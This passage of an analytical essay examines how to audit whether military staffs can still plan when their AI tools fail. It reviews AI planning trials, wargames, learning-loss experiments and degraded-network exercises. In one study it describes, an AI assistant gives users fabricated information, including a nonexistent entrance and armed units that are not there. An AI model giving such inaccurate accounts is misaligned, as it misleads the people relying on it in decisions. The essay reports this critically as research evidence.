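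The July 2026 experiment had a better design. Crews did baseline runs first without the vendors' tools and then with them, and software measured both in real time. The Air Force should therefore have good data on how its crews perform unaided. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, includes no scores for either.

### Trials closer to staff planning

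DASH crews are mostly battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. An auditor would learn more from trials with officers who plan larger operations over hours or days, but few of those trials have measured a group working without AI.

One such comparison may exist, for Thunderforge, a programme that brings AI planning agents to the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, runs the programme, and Scale AI is the vendor. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, reports that independent testers found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The digest identifies the tester only as "a leading defense research organization" and does not give the number of teams, the scenario or the scoring method. The finding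 is best treated as a vendor's claim until the evaluator's own report is public.

The advertising also broadens the claim beyond mission analysis, which is only one of the seven steps. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page promoting an eBook, applies the 36 per cent to "strategic and operational planning time". If mission analysis takes a brigade six of its 24 hours, cutting that step by 36 per cent saves a little over two hours, while cutting the whole process by 36 per cent would save almost nine.

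At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a small number of students had access to a language model in four of the five planning exercises of 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu, a faculty member and a graduate, used surveys and the vendor's usage records to study how the students used the model in *Human-Machine Planning* (2025). They did not time the students or score their plans against plans made without AI, so the trial cannot show whether the model helped.

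It does show where officers are likely to become dependent. Students used the model most during mission analysis, the step that the Fort Polk brigade also gave to AI. They also used it more when working outside their own field. An artillery officer acting as a logistics planner was much keener to consult it than when planning artillery. In the largest exercise, where more students worked in their own specialties, they often found its answers redundant.

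An audit that puts every officer in a familiar job could therefore miss the worst of the problem. In a real headquarters, people go on leave, change posts and get killed, and their replacements may need AI most. To test for this, auditors could make a few officers swap sections for the day.

Students also tended to ask each other before they asked the AI. Chapa and Cantu see this as an obstacle to adoption and recommend planning templates that require AI input at set checkpoints. But the habit is useful to a staff that has lost its network, and an army that follows their advice will have fewer staffs that regularly plan without AI.

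*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame set in the Pacific, which officers played at the US Army War College in July 2025. They were students on a course for theatre army staffs (the headquarters that run Army forces across a region). The organisers at first discouraged one team from using AI, then permitted it. The team immediately asked Scale AI's Donovan, which ran the model GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sensible but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed this thirty minutes into play, and one member still objected: "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

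A second exercise that month, for Army strategists, involved a Chinese cyber-attack. The students never mentioned Taiwan in their proposals, and neither did Donovan. This supports the worry that a human and a machine with the same briefing may share a blind spot. Wilcox and Metcalf go too far in concluding that such models cannot reason about things nobody has mentioned to them, because the example involves only one older model and the students missed Taiwan too.

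Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They do not report a score for a team without AI, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4o. But a better model may not solve the problem illustrated by their first game, because a team that trusts its software more will probably check it less. They advise planners to think about a problem before consulting AI, and to stop using AI when they no longer understand their own plan. Planners can follow this advice only if they are able to work without AI.

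NATO ACT, the alliance command that develops new ways of working, also tested Onebrief, a web-based collaborative planning tool, with NATO planners on unclassified scenarios. The public summary is favourable and stresses the need for tools that work in "degraded and multi-lingual environments". But it contains no times or quality scores, so it doesn't show how well the planners would have done without Onebrief.

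### A controlled experiment in which AI did not help

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes a small but much more carefully reported study. Ten employees of the defence company CAE, none with military experience, protected a simulated industrial site by investigating threats and then dealing with them. Each had a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Everyone played four scenarios, one quiet and one busy with an AI assistant, and one of each without it. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

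In the busy scenarios, participants investigated 84 per cent of threats without the assistant and 67 per cent with it. In the quiet scenarios, they investigated 100 per cent without it and 96 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assistant did not make participants faster, and it made no measurable difference to the share of threats they resolved, which in the busy scenarios was about 42 per cent without it and 41 per cent with it.

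Eye-tracking suggests this was because participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, which wrote in full sentences, and so spent less time watching the site. Most of the assistant's advice was credible, but some of it was made up. It placed the main entrance on the north side, where there was water, and told one user that more armed units were available when there was only one.

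This result may not generalize far. The participants were novices, and their task, directing a guard towards an intruder, was not staff planning and was simple enough to do without advice. The assistant did not know where the units were, and a newer model with a better screen might well have helped. But the study shows that an AI that gives good advice can still make its user perform worse, which is a good reason to time and score people with the tool as well as without it.

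Its design is also useful for thinking about audits of unaided capacity, which should measure whether using the tool in one round affects how people perform without it in the next. Researchers vary the order in experiments like this to cancel out any such carry-over. Each participant had the assistant for only two short scenarios, far too little to produce much carry-over, but an experiment with the same structure could run for six months.

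### What the human scores measure

In all these trials, any human-only results come from people who had not come to depend on the tool being tested. The 48 per cent in DASH 3 measures how well crews performed without AI. It cannot show whether AI has weakened anyone's planning (the skilling effect), because these crews had not been using the tools.

Subtracting 48 from 97 also does not show how much AI helps a crew, because the 97 per cent describes options that a machine generated. A crew using the machine might do better by repairing its mistakes, or worse by choosing badly among its suggestions. DASH 2 and the July 2026 experiment are more useful here because they compared crews working alone with crews that had tools.

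Still, the early DASH scores could become valuable. In 2025 the Air Force tested some crews that had never used such tools, and crews like that will soon be hard to find. If it has kept the scenarios, the crews' answers and the scoring sheets, it could give the same problems in 2028, with the AI switched off, to crews who have used AI every day for two years. Judges could score the old and new answers together without knowing which were which. The comparison would be imperfect because the crews would differ in other ways, such as training and experience, but it would be much better than having no baseline.

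The Air Force may lose this opportunity because of how it measures improvement. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the laboratory, told SIGNAL Media that it sets its baseline according to what it can currently do. That is sensible for judging whether a new product is an improvement. But once crews use AI routinely, the baseline will include AI, and the human-only score will disappear unless someone keeps measuring it.

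The US Army Research Institute studied planning by hand in the 1980s and 1990s, before any of these tools existed, and its research could supply a baseline for staffs. Its average scores are as hard to compare with today's as old exercise records are. But if the original problems and plans survive, an army could give the same problems to today's staffs and have one panel grade both sets of plans. That would show whether staffs plan better or worse by hand than they did then, but not whether AI caused the change.

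### If machines plan better, why test people?

A critic could accept that DASH 3 has all these flaws and still object to an audit. The critic could argue that AI is already faster than staffs, is improving quickly, and will probably soon produce better plans than most staffs for most problems, so an audit would test a skill that officers no longer need.

The critic is right that a commander with a working, trustworthy machine should use it. But an audit is about the times when the machine is missing or the commander has good reason to reject its plan. The right comparison for the staff's 48 per cent is then whatever the headquarters would do without a plan, not the machine's 97 per cent.

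A little algebra makes the disagreement clearer. Let *q* be the chance that a staff has to plan without its AI on a given occasion. Let *h*₁ be the quality of its unaided plans if it practises planning by hand, and *h*₀ their quality if it does not. Practice has a cost, because those hours could have gone into learning to use AI well. Call the resulting loss of quality in AI-aided plans *c*. Practice is then worthwhile if

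*q*(*h*₁ − *h*₀) > (1 − *q*)*c*.

This formula does not include the quality of the machine's own plans. If *q* is 5 per cent and practice improves unaided plans by 20 points, practice is worthwhile as long as it lowers the quality of aided plans by less than about one point. If *q* is only 1 per cent, the loss must be less than about 0.2 points. Armies are now guessing the values of *h*₁ and *h*₀, which an audit would measure.

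The formula gives every occasion equal weight, so it probably understates the case for practice. An enemy who can cut a headquarters' network will want to do it just before an attack, when a bad plan would kill the most people.

The stronger form of the objection concerns *q*. A headquarters could keep a capable model on its own computers, which would still work after the enemy cut the network. Having several such models from different suppliers would make losing AI entirely even rarer. If this works, armies will need less unaided planning than they do now and could reasonably test it less often.

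Local models would not remove the problem of distrust. The War College team had a working machine but a bad plan, and it needed people who could see the flaw and make a different plan. People also have to judge whether the machines are as good as their scores. Henley reports that the operators at MASH served as expert evaluators who looked for faults in the AI's reasoning. Software can check whether a plan has enough fuel, but armies still want officers to judge whether it is worth the expected casualties, and officers have so far learned to do that by planning operations themselves.

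## Experiments and field studies on people who lose a tool

Suppose the brigade's AI fails just as the order to hold the bridge arrives, and 24 hours later the staff has one mediocre option instead of three good ones. The cause may be lost skill, if the operations officer once built good courses of action by hand but is now out of practice. It may be unlearned skill, if a captain has planned with AI since joining the staff and never learned to plan without it. Or it may be reduced persistence, if both officers can plan by hand but find it so slow after months of AI that they stop at the first passable option.

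The skilling effect combines all three, and a single exercise would not distinguish them, although each needs a different remedy. The evidence on them comes from schoolchildren, programmers, online volunteers, doctors and pilots, not military staffs.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, participants solved fractions such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a chatbot that already had the solution to each problem, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. After 12 problems the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same three problems alone. Participants could skip problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign that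 someone had stopped trying.

The table gives the results for the last three problems, when nobody had help.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, better design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with the chatbot could pass that check without understanding fractions. They dropped 43 of the 163 people who had no AI and only 6 of the 191 who had it, which left more weak participants in the AI group.

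In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone without AI at the start. They also gave the comparison group a panel of worked solutions that later vanished, so that both groups lost something from their screens. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. So the largest and best-designed fractions experiment is much stronger evidence for a loss of performance than for a loss of persistence.

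In all three experiments, the increase in skipped problems was about half the size of the drop in solved problems. Even if participants would have solved every extra problem they skipped, giving up would explain only about half the drop. The rest came from wrong answers.

The comparison group may have done better because it had just done a dozen problems by hand and was warmed up. This explanation is simpler than adults forgetting fractions after fifteen minutes with a chatbot, which is unlikely. If it is right, the effect might fade quickly once people start working alone again. Liu and colleagues tested participants only immediately after removing the AI, so they could not tell whether the effect fades.

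Participants earned the same fee however they performed, whereas officers expecting an attack have strong reasons to keep going. Reduced persistence may therefore be a bigger problem in an audit than in a war. It would also be harder to detect in a headquarters than among the participants, who had a skip button. A tired staff might drop the wargame or submit one option when the commander asked for three.

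### Never learning in the first place

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each 90-minute session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised it and then took an exam without notes or laptops. The school had placed pupils in classes at random, and the researchers divided about fifty classes into three groups. One group practised with textbooks and notes, one also had a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, and one had a tutoring version of the chatbot that gave hints and withheld answers.

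The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but pupils who used it did 17 per cent worse in the exam than pupils who had practised without AI. The group without AI averaged 32 points out of 100, and the chatbot group scored about 5 points lower. The hint-giving tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and made no detectable difference to exam scores.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and gave the right answer only about half the time. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but this might not help pupils learn. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was pupils asking for solutions instead of working them out.

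The pupils who used the chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, so a staff's opinion of its own readiness is weak evidence. The AI also narrowed the gap between weak and strong pupils during practice but not in the exam. A commander who sees only AI-aided work may therefore not know which officers to rely on when the AI fails. The study's main weakness is that the exam came straight after practice and used very similar problems, so the result may not hold weeks later.

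Experienced adults can also learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. All had to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none had used before. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it. InfoQ (2026) reports average test scores of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the others. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

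The largest gap was in debugging, or working out why code fails, which is the part of programming most like finding the flaw in a machine's plan. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught people how Trio works. The session lasted about an hour, and the programmers did not need to learn Trio for their jobs. Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so the result is evidence that people using AI can fail to learn a new skill, not that they lose one they already have.

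Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping the comparison group from using AI. In their first pilot, 35 per cent of that group used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did after stricter warnings. An auditor would therefore have to collect participants' phones. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a similar problem on a large learning platform, where students' scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones after ChatGPT's release. A poorly supervised audit could likewise make a staff appear to be getting better at planning without AI when it was getting worse.

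Other studies cover longer periods. Fan summarises a trial by Barcaui (2025) with 120 people. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. This trial is the closest of these experiments to a no-notice test. Rogelberg (2026), in *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*, reports on 30 months of records from more than 26,000 Chinese high-school students. Trattner notes that the students were not randomly assigned to use AI. The researchers compared students who adopted it at different times, and those students may have differed in other ways.

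AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it in supervised, in-person sessions. On later tests without AI, the students who had used it scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. They were still ahead a week later. According to Fan, the gains went mostly to students who asked the AI to explain things, and students who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

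### Asking for help or asking for the answer

In several of these studies, people who asked for explanations did better afterwards than people who asked for answers. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the seven programmers who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent on the quiz, while the four who had the AI write all their code averaged 39 per cent. In the second fractions experiment, people who mainly took answers from the chatbot later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent.

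The researchers did not choose how each person used the tool, though, and good students may ask better questions. In the fractions experiment, people who had the chatbot but ignored it solved 89 per cent of the last problems, compared with 77 per cent for people who never had it. Both groups had worked by hand, so the difference probably reflects the kind of person who chooses not to use a chatbot.

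Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to change how people use AI. They gave 704 British adults ten fraction problems to practise on and then six to solve alone. Most participants had a chatbot that explained the method but gave the full answer only on request. After each problem, some of them saw a short note about how they had used the chatbot and what that meant for their practice. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help. The scores on the last six problems were:

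| Practice condition | Solved alone |
|---|---|
| No AI | 65% |
| AI only | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 67% |
| AI with points for using less help | 58% |
| AI with both | 64% |

The feedback brought scores close to those of people who had no AI, but the 3-point gap between "no AI" and "AI only" could easily be chance, so there may have been no loss to repair. The evidence that feedback helped at all is weak. Maier and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the direction they predicted. They estimated that feedback multiplied the odds of solving a problem by 1.51, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.98 to 2.33, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

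The AI did little harm. Maier and colleagues suggest this was because people had to ask for whole answers, and so rarely took them. Fewer than 40 per cent of the AI-only group ever did, whereas 61 per cent of people in the second fractions experiment mainly used their chatbot for answers. If this explanation is right, the design of a planning tool matters a great deal. Agent Network produces options continuously, so an officer never has to ask for one.

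The points reduced chatbot use but did not improve scores. An army that just told its officers to use less AI might get the same result, although officers' motives differ from those of volunteers collecting points with no cash value.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles to study the same problem. Their 124 American graduates put six objects in order from a list of clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask an AI for help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and lost the participant part of a point. The researchers randomly assigned people to have no AI, AI with a small deduction per request, or AI with a larger deduction.

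In the final phase all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-AI group took longer, at about 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people who had never had AI. People were assigned to these groups at random, so the cheap AI probably caused the difference. An auditor who counted only correct answers would have missed it, which is another reason to report time separately from quality.

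Wu and colleagues also used each person's performance in the middle phase to predict how well they would do alone. The predictions were about 6 per cent above the actual scores of people who had asked for AI help, and too low for people who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so the comparison was not randomised, and people who were learning slowly may have asked more often. Whatever the reason for the gap, a commander cannot safely infer a staff's unaided capacity from plans the staff made with AI.

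The share of time people spent working alone before making a request predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. This result was also observational, not randomised. It fits Wilcox and Metcalf's advice that planners should think about a problem before consulting AI.

### Losing a skill people once had

Good evidence that AI makes experts worse is scarce. The best-known example is a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Before their hospitals introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, the doctors found at least one in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4 per cent in examinations they did without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study and the criticism of it.

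If lost skill caused the whole drop, about six more patients in every hundred would go home with a growth the doctor would once have found. But the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many growths they were likely to have. The study also had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. If the doctors had become less skilled, one would also expect falls in the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, but neither fell significantly. An earlier randomised trial had found no benefit from the same class of AI, so it is less clear that doctors could have come to depend on it.

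Critics also pointed out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. If they had started to hurry, the problem would be closer to reduced persistence than to lost skill, and setting a minimum inspection time might fix it. In July 2026 Margondai and colleagues still described the study as the main field evidence that AI causes experts to lose skill.

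Aviation has a longer history with automation. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots' manual flying in a simulator. According to Margondai and colleagues, the pilots' hand skills were largely intact, but they had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Trattner also lists navigation and remembering procedures among the skills that fade when pilots seldom practise them. A simulator session cannot establish whether a pilot who navigates badly has forgotten how or was never good at it. An autopilot is also a very different tool from a language model.

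If the same pattern holds in a headquarters, planning is at risk because it is almost entirely thinking. The nearest equivalents of hand skills are drawing map overlays, plotting positions and formatting orders correctly. A staff that had lost its AI might still do these well and look competent, yet fail to notice that its ammunition trucks and the retreating division need the same bridge. Auditors should therefore give little credit for neat maps and orders.

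People who use a tool, including experts, do not always lose skill. Trattner cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024), who found no loss of skill after AI had helped people make a series of decisions in a changing situation. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of dozens of classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' problem-solving. They add that people using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, whereas a language model can take over that decision too.

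### From individuals to a staff

Participants in the fractions experiments used AI for about 15 minutes, while a staff officer might use it for years. Multiplying the 6-point loss to match would be a mistake, because the loss could grow as skills fade or shrink as people learn what to hand over and what to do themselves. Some of it may also disappear within hours of losing the tool. Auditors could check this by setting a second problem the next day without any teaching in between. A large improvement would suggest that much of the first day's trouble was adjustment, though practice would account for a little of the improvement.

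*Experience.* Fan distinguishes skill that a person already has from skill the person is still acquiring, and applies the distinction separately to each subject. By that standard, the officers in Chapa and Cantu's study relied on AI more in subjects they were still learning. The experiments on students and programmers are therefore relevant to much of a staff, not only to its lieutenants. The studies of doctors and pilots are a better guide to what might happen to a colonel with twenty years of planning experience, but they are the weakest evidence on AI.

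All these studies measured people who worked alone, and a small individual loss can become a large one in a staff. Suppose a plan needs sound work from six sections, each of which independently has a 95 per cent chance of providing it. The chance that all six do so is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. If losing the AI lowers each section's chance to 90 per cent, the chance that all six provide sound work falls by about 20 points, to 53 per cent.

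Other tasks need only one person to get them right. If three planners each have a 60 per cent chance of realising that the enemy might cross upstream by boat, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. If each planner's chance falls to 50 per cent, the staff's chance falls only to about 88 per cent. This assumes that the planners think independently, which is less likely if they trained together and have used the same software for years.

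Both calculations use invented numbers, but they show why experiments on individuals can't predict a staff's capacity to plan without AI, so the staff has to be tested together.

### Telling the three causes apart

Auditors can look for signs of each cause in how the staff works as well as in the plans it produces.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Officers planned well by hand in the past and recover quickly with practice | Regular planning without AI |
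| Unlearned skill | Officers have only ever planned with AI and cannot explain the steps | Teaching, then supervised practice |
| Reduced persistence | Officers stop early or skip steps, but do good work when told to continue | Minimum standards for unaided work, and practice at finishing it |

Reduced persistence is the easiest to test for. If the staff hands in one option at hour 15 and stops, the auditors can record this and then order two more options by hour 24. If the new options are good, the officers were able to plan all along. The auditors should score the work before and after the order separately, because a staff that needs an outsider to keep it working has less unaided capacity than one that does not.

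It is harder to tell whether an officer has lost a skill or never learned it. Old exercise reports may show that a major was good at planning before AI arrived, but they usually cover the staff as a whole. A second method is to give everyone a day of practice and then a new problem. People generally recover an old skill faster than they learn a new one, so a major who was merely rusty should improve more than a lieutenant who never learned. The result will be ambiguous, because the major may also be a faster learner.

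Most staffs will probably have some of each problem, and the wrong remedy could waste a lot of time. A week of lessons on mission analysis would do little for a major who knows the method but gives up after an hour, and a lieutenant who has never seen it done properly would gain little from being told to try harder. Aviation offers a precedent for helping rusty experts. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration responded to overreliance on autopilot by recommending that pilots use it less.

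AI could help teach officers who never learned to plan without it. Fan describes a randomised trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026) in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI judged and guided their attempts. Their performance rose by almost a full standard deviation on most measures. A lieutenant could similarly write a course of action by hand and then have an AI critique it, much as the executive officer at Fort Polk had a tool generate awkward questions. Empathic communication is very different from military planning, but staffs could try this with software they already have.

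## Exercises that take tools away from headquarters

A degraded-mode exercise withholds some or all of a headquarters' normal digital tools or networks. Unlike the experiments on pupils and programmers, it tests people who depend on one another's work. But armed forces designed these exercises around jamming and cyber-attack, and a staff can cope with both without doing any planning unaided.

### Four days without the internet

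In May 2025 an operations group of the Missouri Air National Guard, which flies C-130 transport aircraft, spent four days under a simulated cyber-attack. Task & Purpose's *This National Guard unit went completely analog to simulate a cyber attack* reports that the group had to work without the internet, GPS or phones. The internet went down for hours at a time on the first two days and completely on the last two. The aircraft still had to take off, drop water and ammunition to troops, and land.

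Crews drew their missions on whiteboards instead of showing PowerPoint slides. Runners carried sticky notes with takeoff details half a mile across the base. Pilots navigated with a clock, a paper chart and landmarks, and people on the ground used smoke to warn them that the enemy had reached the drop zone. Support staff tried using satellite phones to get weather reports from stations outside the jammed area.

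Everything took longer because a routine question about fuel or repairs now needed a runner. Messages could also change slightly as they passed from person to person, and one wrong takeoff time can disrupt several other plans. Captain Kyle Hutchison, the pilot who planned the exercise, called the navigation "eye opening". Everyone had learned the technique in training, but nobody had used it for a long time. That sounds like lost skill, which a unit is unlikely to notice while GPS works.

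The exercise is much weaker as a measurement. The published account gives no delivery times, error counts or scores, either for the exercise or for a normal week. Resupply flights are a familiar job for a transport unit, so the crews did not have to develop several options for a new problem. The account does not mention AI.

During the Missouri exercise, the rest of the base carried on as usual, which left the operations group in what Lieutenant Colonel Jason Lehman, the wing's chief of safety, called an "exercise bubble". An audit of planning could run into the same difficulty. If a brigade planned without AI while its division kept it, a friend at division could send over a finished mission analysis, so the auditors would have to check everything that enters the headquarters. They would not face another problem from Missouri, where air traffic controllers still had to watch for civilian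 aircraft near the base.

### What an Army evaluator marks

The US Army evaluates a unit's collective tasks, including staff planning, with training and evaluation outlines. Each outline lists the task's conditions, standard and steps, and an evaluator marks each step GO or NO GO. The U.S. Army's *Mission Training Plan for Headquarters, Forward Support Battalion* (2001), written for a unit that supplies a brigade and repairs its equipment, already matched each of the unit's missions to a set of collective tasks.

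Physical steps are easy to mark. Before crossing contaminated ground, a unit has to close its vehicles' air vents and windows, and the evaluator can see whether it has done so. Planning is harder to mark this way. At the bridge, an external assessor could watch the staff analyse the mission, develop three courses of action and wargame them, and mark each step GO even if all three plans ignored the enemy's boats.

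If a step requires the courses of action to be feasible, the assessor has to judge the plan. But a GO means only that the plan was good enough, so a barely workable plan and an excellent one get the same mark. A list of steps mainly shows whether a staff followed the method, so an audit would also need the measures of option quality.

The existing system has two features an audit could borrow. An Army company (roughly a hundred soldiers) can earn the top ratings on its own, simpler planning procedure only in an external evaluation. It is also supposed to practise the procedure some of the time in full chemical protective gear, including masks and gloves. The Army evidently accepts that a planning task should sometimes be done under a handicap. It could add a similar line to the outlines for brigade and division staffs, requiring some repetitions without AI.

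The top ratings require a company to perform its task under standard conditions, which include communications with higher headquarters. Read literally, this rule would deny a top rating to a company that planned brilliantly with dead radios. Commanders want good ratings, so such a rule gives them little reason to volunteer for a harder test. If the Army wanted staffs to plan without AI, it would have to count that practice toward their ratings.

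### What trainers see in division exercises

The U.S. Army trains its division and corps staffs in Warfighter exercises, which are large simulated battles. These exercises don't routinely take away the staff's planning tools, but the trainers' observations give a baseline for how well staffs plan. The first of the top five observations in *MCTP FY23 Key Observations* (2024) is that units develop an incomplete operational framework, which is how a headquarters organises its battlefield and its effort. Units also have no means of adjusting the framework once the fighting starts.

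Harrell describes another weakness in how plans change hands. One group of division planners works on the battle after next, then passes its plan to a second group, which refines it for the next battle. Often the first group just leaves digital files in a folder. Harrell recommends a map board with overlays, paper products alongside the digital ones, and a face-to-face briefing, which can take as little as fifteen minutes. Because the second group is new to the plan, it may spot problems that the first no longer notices.

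The map board would also remain usable during a network failure, which might cut staff off from a folder on a shared drive. Some command posts still use map boards. A photograph in *All According to Plan* (Hammond, Dean and Delts, 2025) shows soldiers holding an operations meeting over a terrain map at a 2017 artillery exercise in Germany. It does not show that anyone had taken their computers away, and staff can also use a paper map to display a plan that software drafted.

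### Communications, data and the AI planner

"Going dark" can mean cutting communications, removing data or removing the AI planner. Each of these alone leaves the staff a different way to keep using AI, which is easy to miss in an exercise that does all three at once.

| What the organisers remove | What the staff at the bridge loses | How it could still use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | Contact with the division, the battalions and cloud services | A model running on a computer inside the headquarters |
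| Data | Current information on terrain, weather, supplies and units | The same model, working from reports that officers type in |
| The AI planner | Summaries, drafts and suggested options | Documents that AI produced the day before |

*Cutting communications*, which armies practise for, is becoming a worse test of unaided planning. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume that connections will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations. Daniels expects AI to help in those conditions, for example with tools that piece together a picture of the battle from fragmentary information. If such tools work, a brigade could lose every link to the outside world and still have a local computer draft its courses of action. The exercise would then show that the brigade can plan without a network, but not that it can plan without AI.

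*Removing data* tests the quality of a staff's information as well as its planning skill. The digital platforms that Hammond and colleagues advocate continually update planners on terrain, weather, unit readiness and supplies. If a staff loses these feeds, it might plan the far-bank defence around yesterday's figure of 400 artillery rounds when the guns have only 150 left. The plan would fail, although the officers may have reasoned well from the information they had. An auditor who wants to measure planning skill should leave the data feeds on or give every staff the same printed figures.

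*Removing the AI planner* most closely simulates a commander losing trust in the AI. The radios work and the data are current, but the officers have to do the planning themselves. The exercise requires disabling any local models and the AI features in other software, and collecting personal phones.

A staff that loses access to AI during an exercise might still not be planning unaided. If it knows that AI will be removed on Tuesday, it can spend Monday using AI to generate an enemy analysis, movement tables and a dozen generic schemes for defending a river crossing. It can then do very well on Tuesday without a network, live data or AI, because its officers only have to choose among plans that AI wrote.

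A folder of ready-made plans could save a brigade whose AI fails at a bad moment, and an army might reasonably test whether the plans are any good. But they help only as long as events resemble what the staff expected. To measure how well the staff can plan without AI, the auditors should take the folder away and issue a new mission after the AI has gone. For example, they could order a brigade that has been preparing to hold a bridge to escort a convoy of refugees out of a town forty kilometres to the south.

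Removing tools in stages also helps separate the effect of losing AI from the effect of losing data and communications. In an invented example, comparable staffs take three hours to produce a first usable option with all their tools, seven hours without the AI planner, and twelve hours without AI, data or communications. Losing the AI planner adds four hours, and losing data and communications as well adds another five. If an exercise removed everything at once, people would see only a nine-hour delay and might blame all of it on dependence on AI.

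The delay attributed to each tool depends partly on the order in which the tools are removed. An AI planner is less useful without current data, so removing it last might appear to add only an hour or two to planning. Auditors interested in what happens when a commander distrusts the AI should remove it first, because a commander who rejects its plan will normally still have a working radio.

### Why exercise directors hold back

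Military exercises are expensive and serve many purposes, so the people who run them often keep realistic attacks from disrupting those purposes. The best evidence comes from the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which sponsors "red teams" of friendly specialists who play enemy hackers during large exercises and studies how well commands keep working.

In fiscal 2015 the red teams could often have disrupted operations, but DOT&E reported that exercise authorities seldom let them attack as fully as an advanced enemy would. It believed commands were reluctant because they had so many other training objectives. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* for fiscal 2021 describes the same reluctance and warns that it gives troops and leaders a "false sense of confidence".

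The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered realistic conditions in all major exercises so that forces would learn to operate with damaged networks. Ten years later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 reported that most exercises allowed some enemy hacking and that defences against weaker attackers had improved. But exercise directors still seldom permitted effects that would put leaders and operators under real stress, so DOT&E had only limited data on whether forces could carry on under attack by an advanced enemy.

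Exercise directors have reason to limit cyber-attacks on headquarters. DOT&E concedes that a five-day exercise is barely long enough to confirm that a force can perform its basic missions. Large exercises cost between $8 million and $18 million, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2020). If a cyber-attack paralyses the headquarters for one day of a five-day, $10 million exercise, pilots, supply units and allied officers may spend $2 million worth of exercise time waiting for orders. The test office would learn a great deal from that day, but the director has promised training to everyone else.

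The same conflict would probably affect an exercise that took AI away from planners. A staff without AI might take twice as long and produce a worse plan, which every unit below it would then have to carry out. A director could easily decide to switch the AI back on after a few hours. The auditors would then have data only from those hours, when the staff had barely finished mission analysis.

More recent reports are somewhat more encouraging. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2023 says that many commands were making their exercises more realistic. US Indo-Pacific Command was leading a move from training exercises to "mission rehearsals", in which forces practise their wartime tasks under more realistic attack. DOT&E was also preparing a wargame to familiarise leaders with degraded conditions that training exercises still did not generally allow. However, DOT&E's *Executive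 Summary* (2024) says that its testing was limited partly by missing data on how missions were affected. The data were missing because the tests took place during training exercises or daily operations that still gave them low priority.

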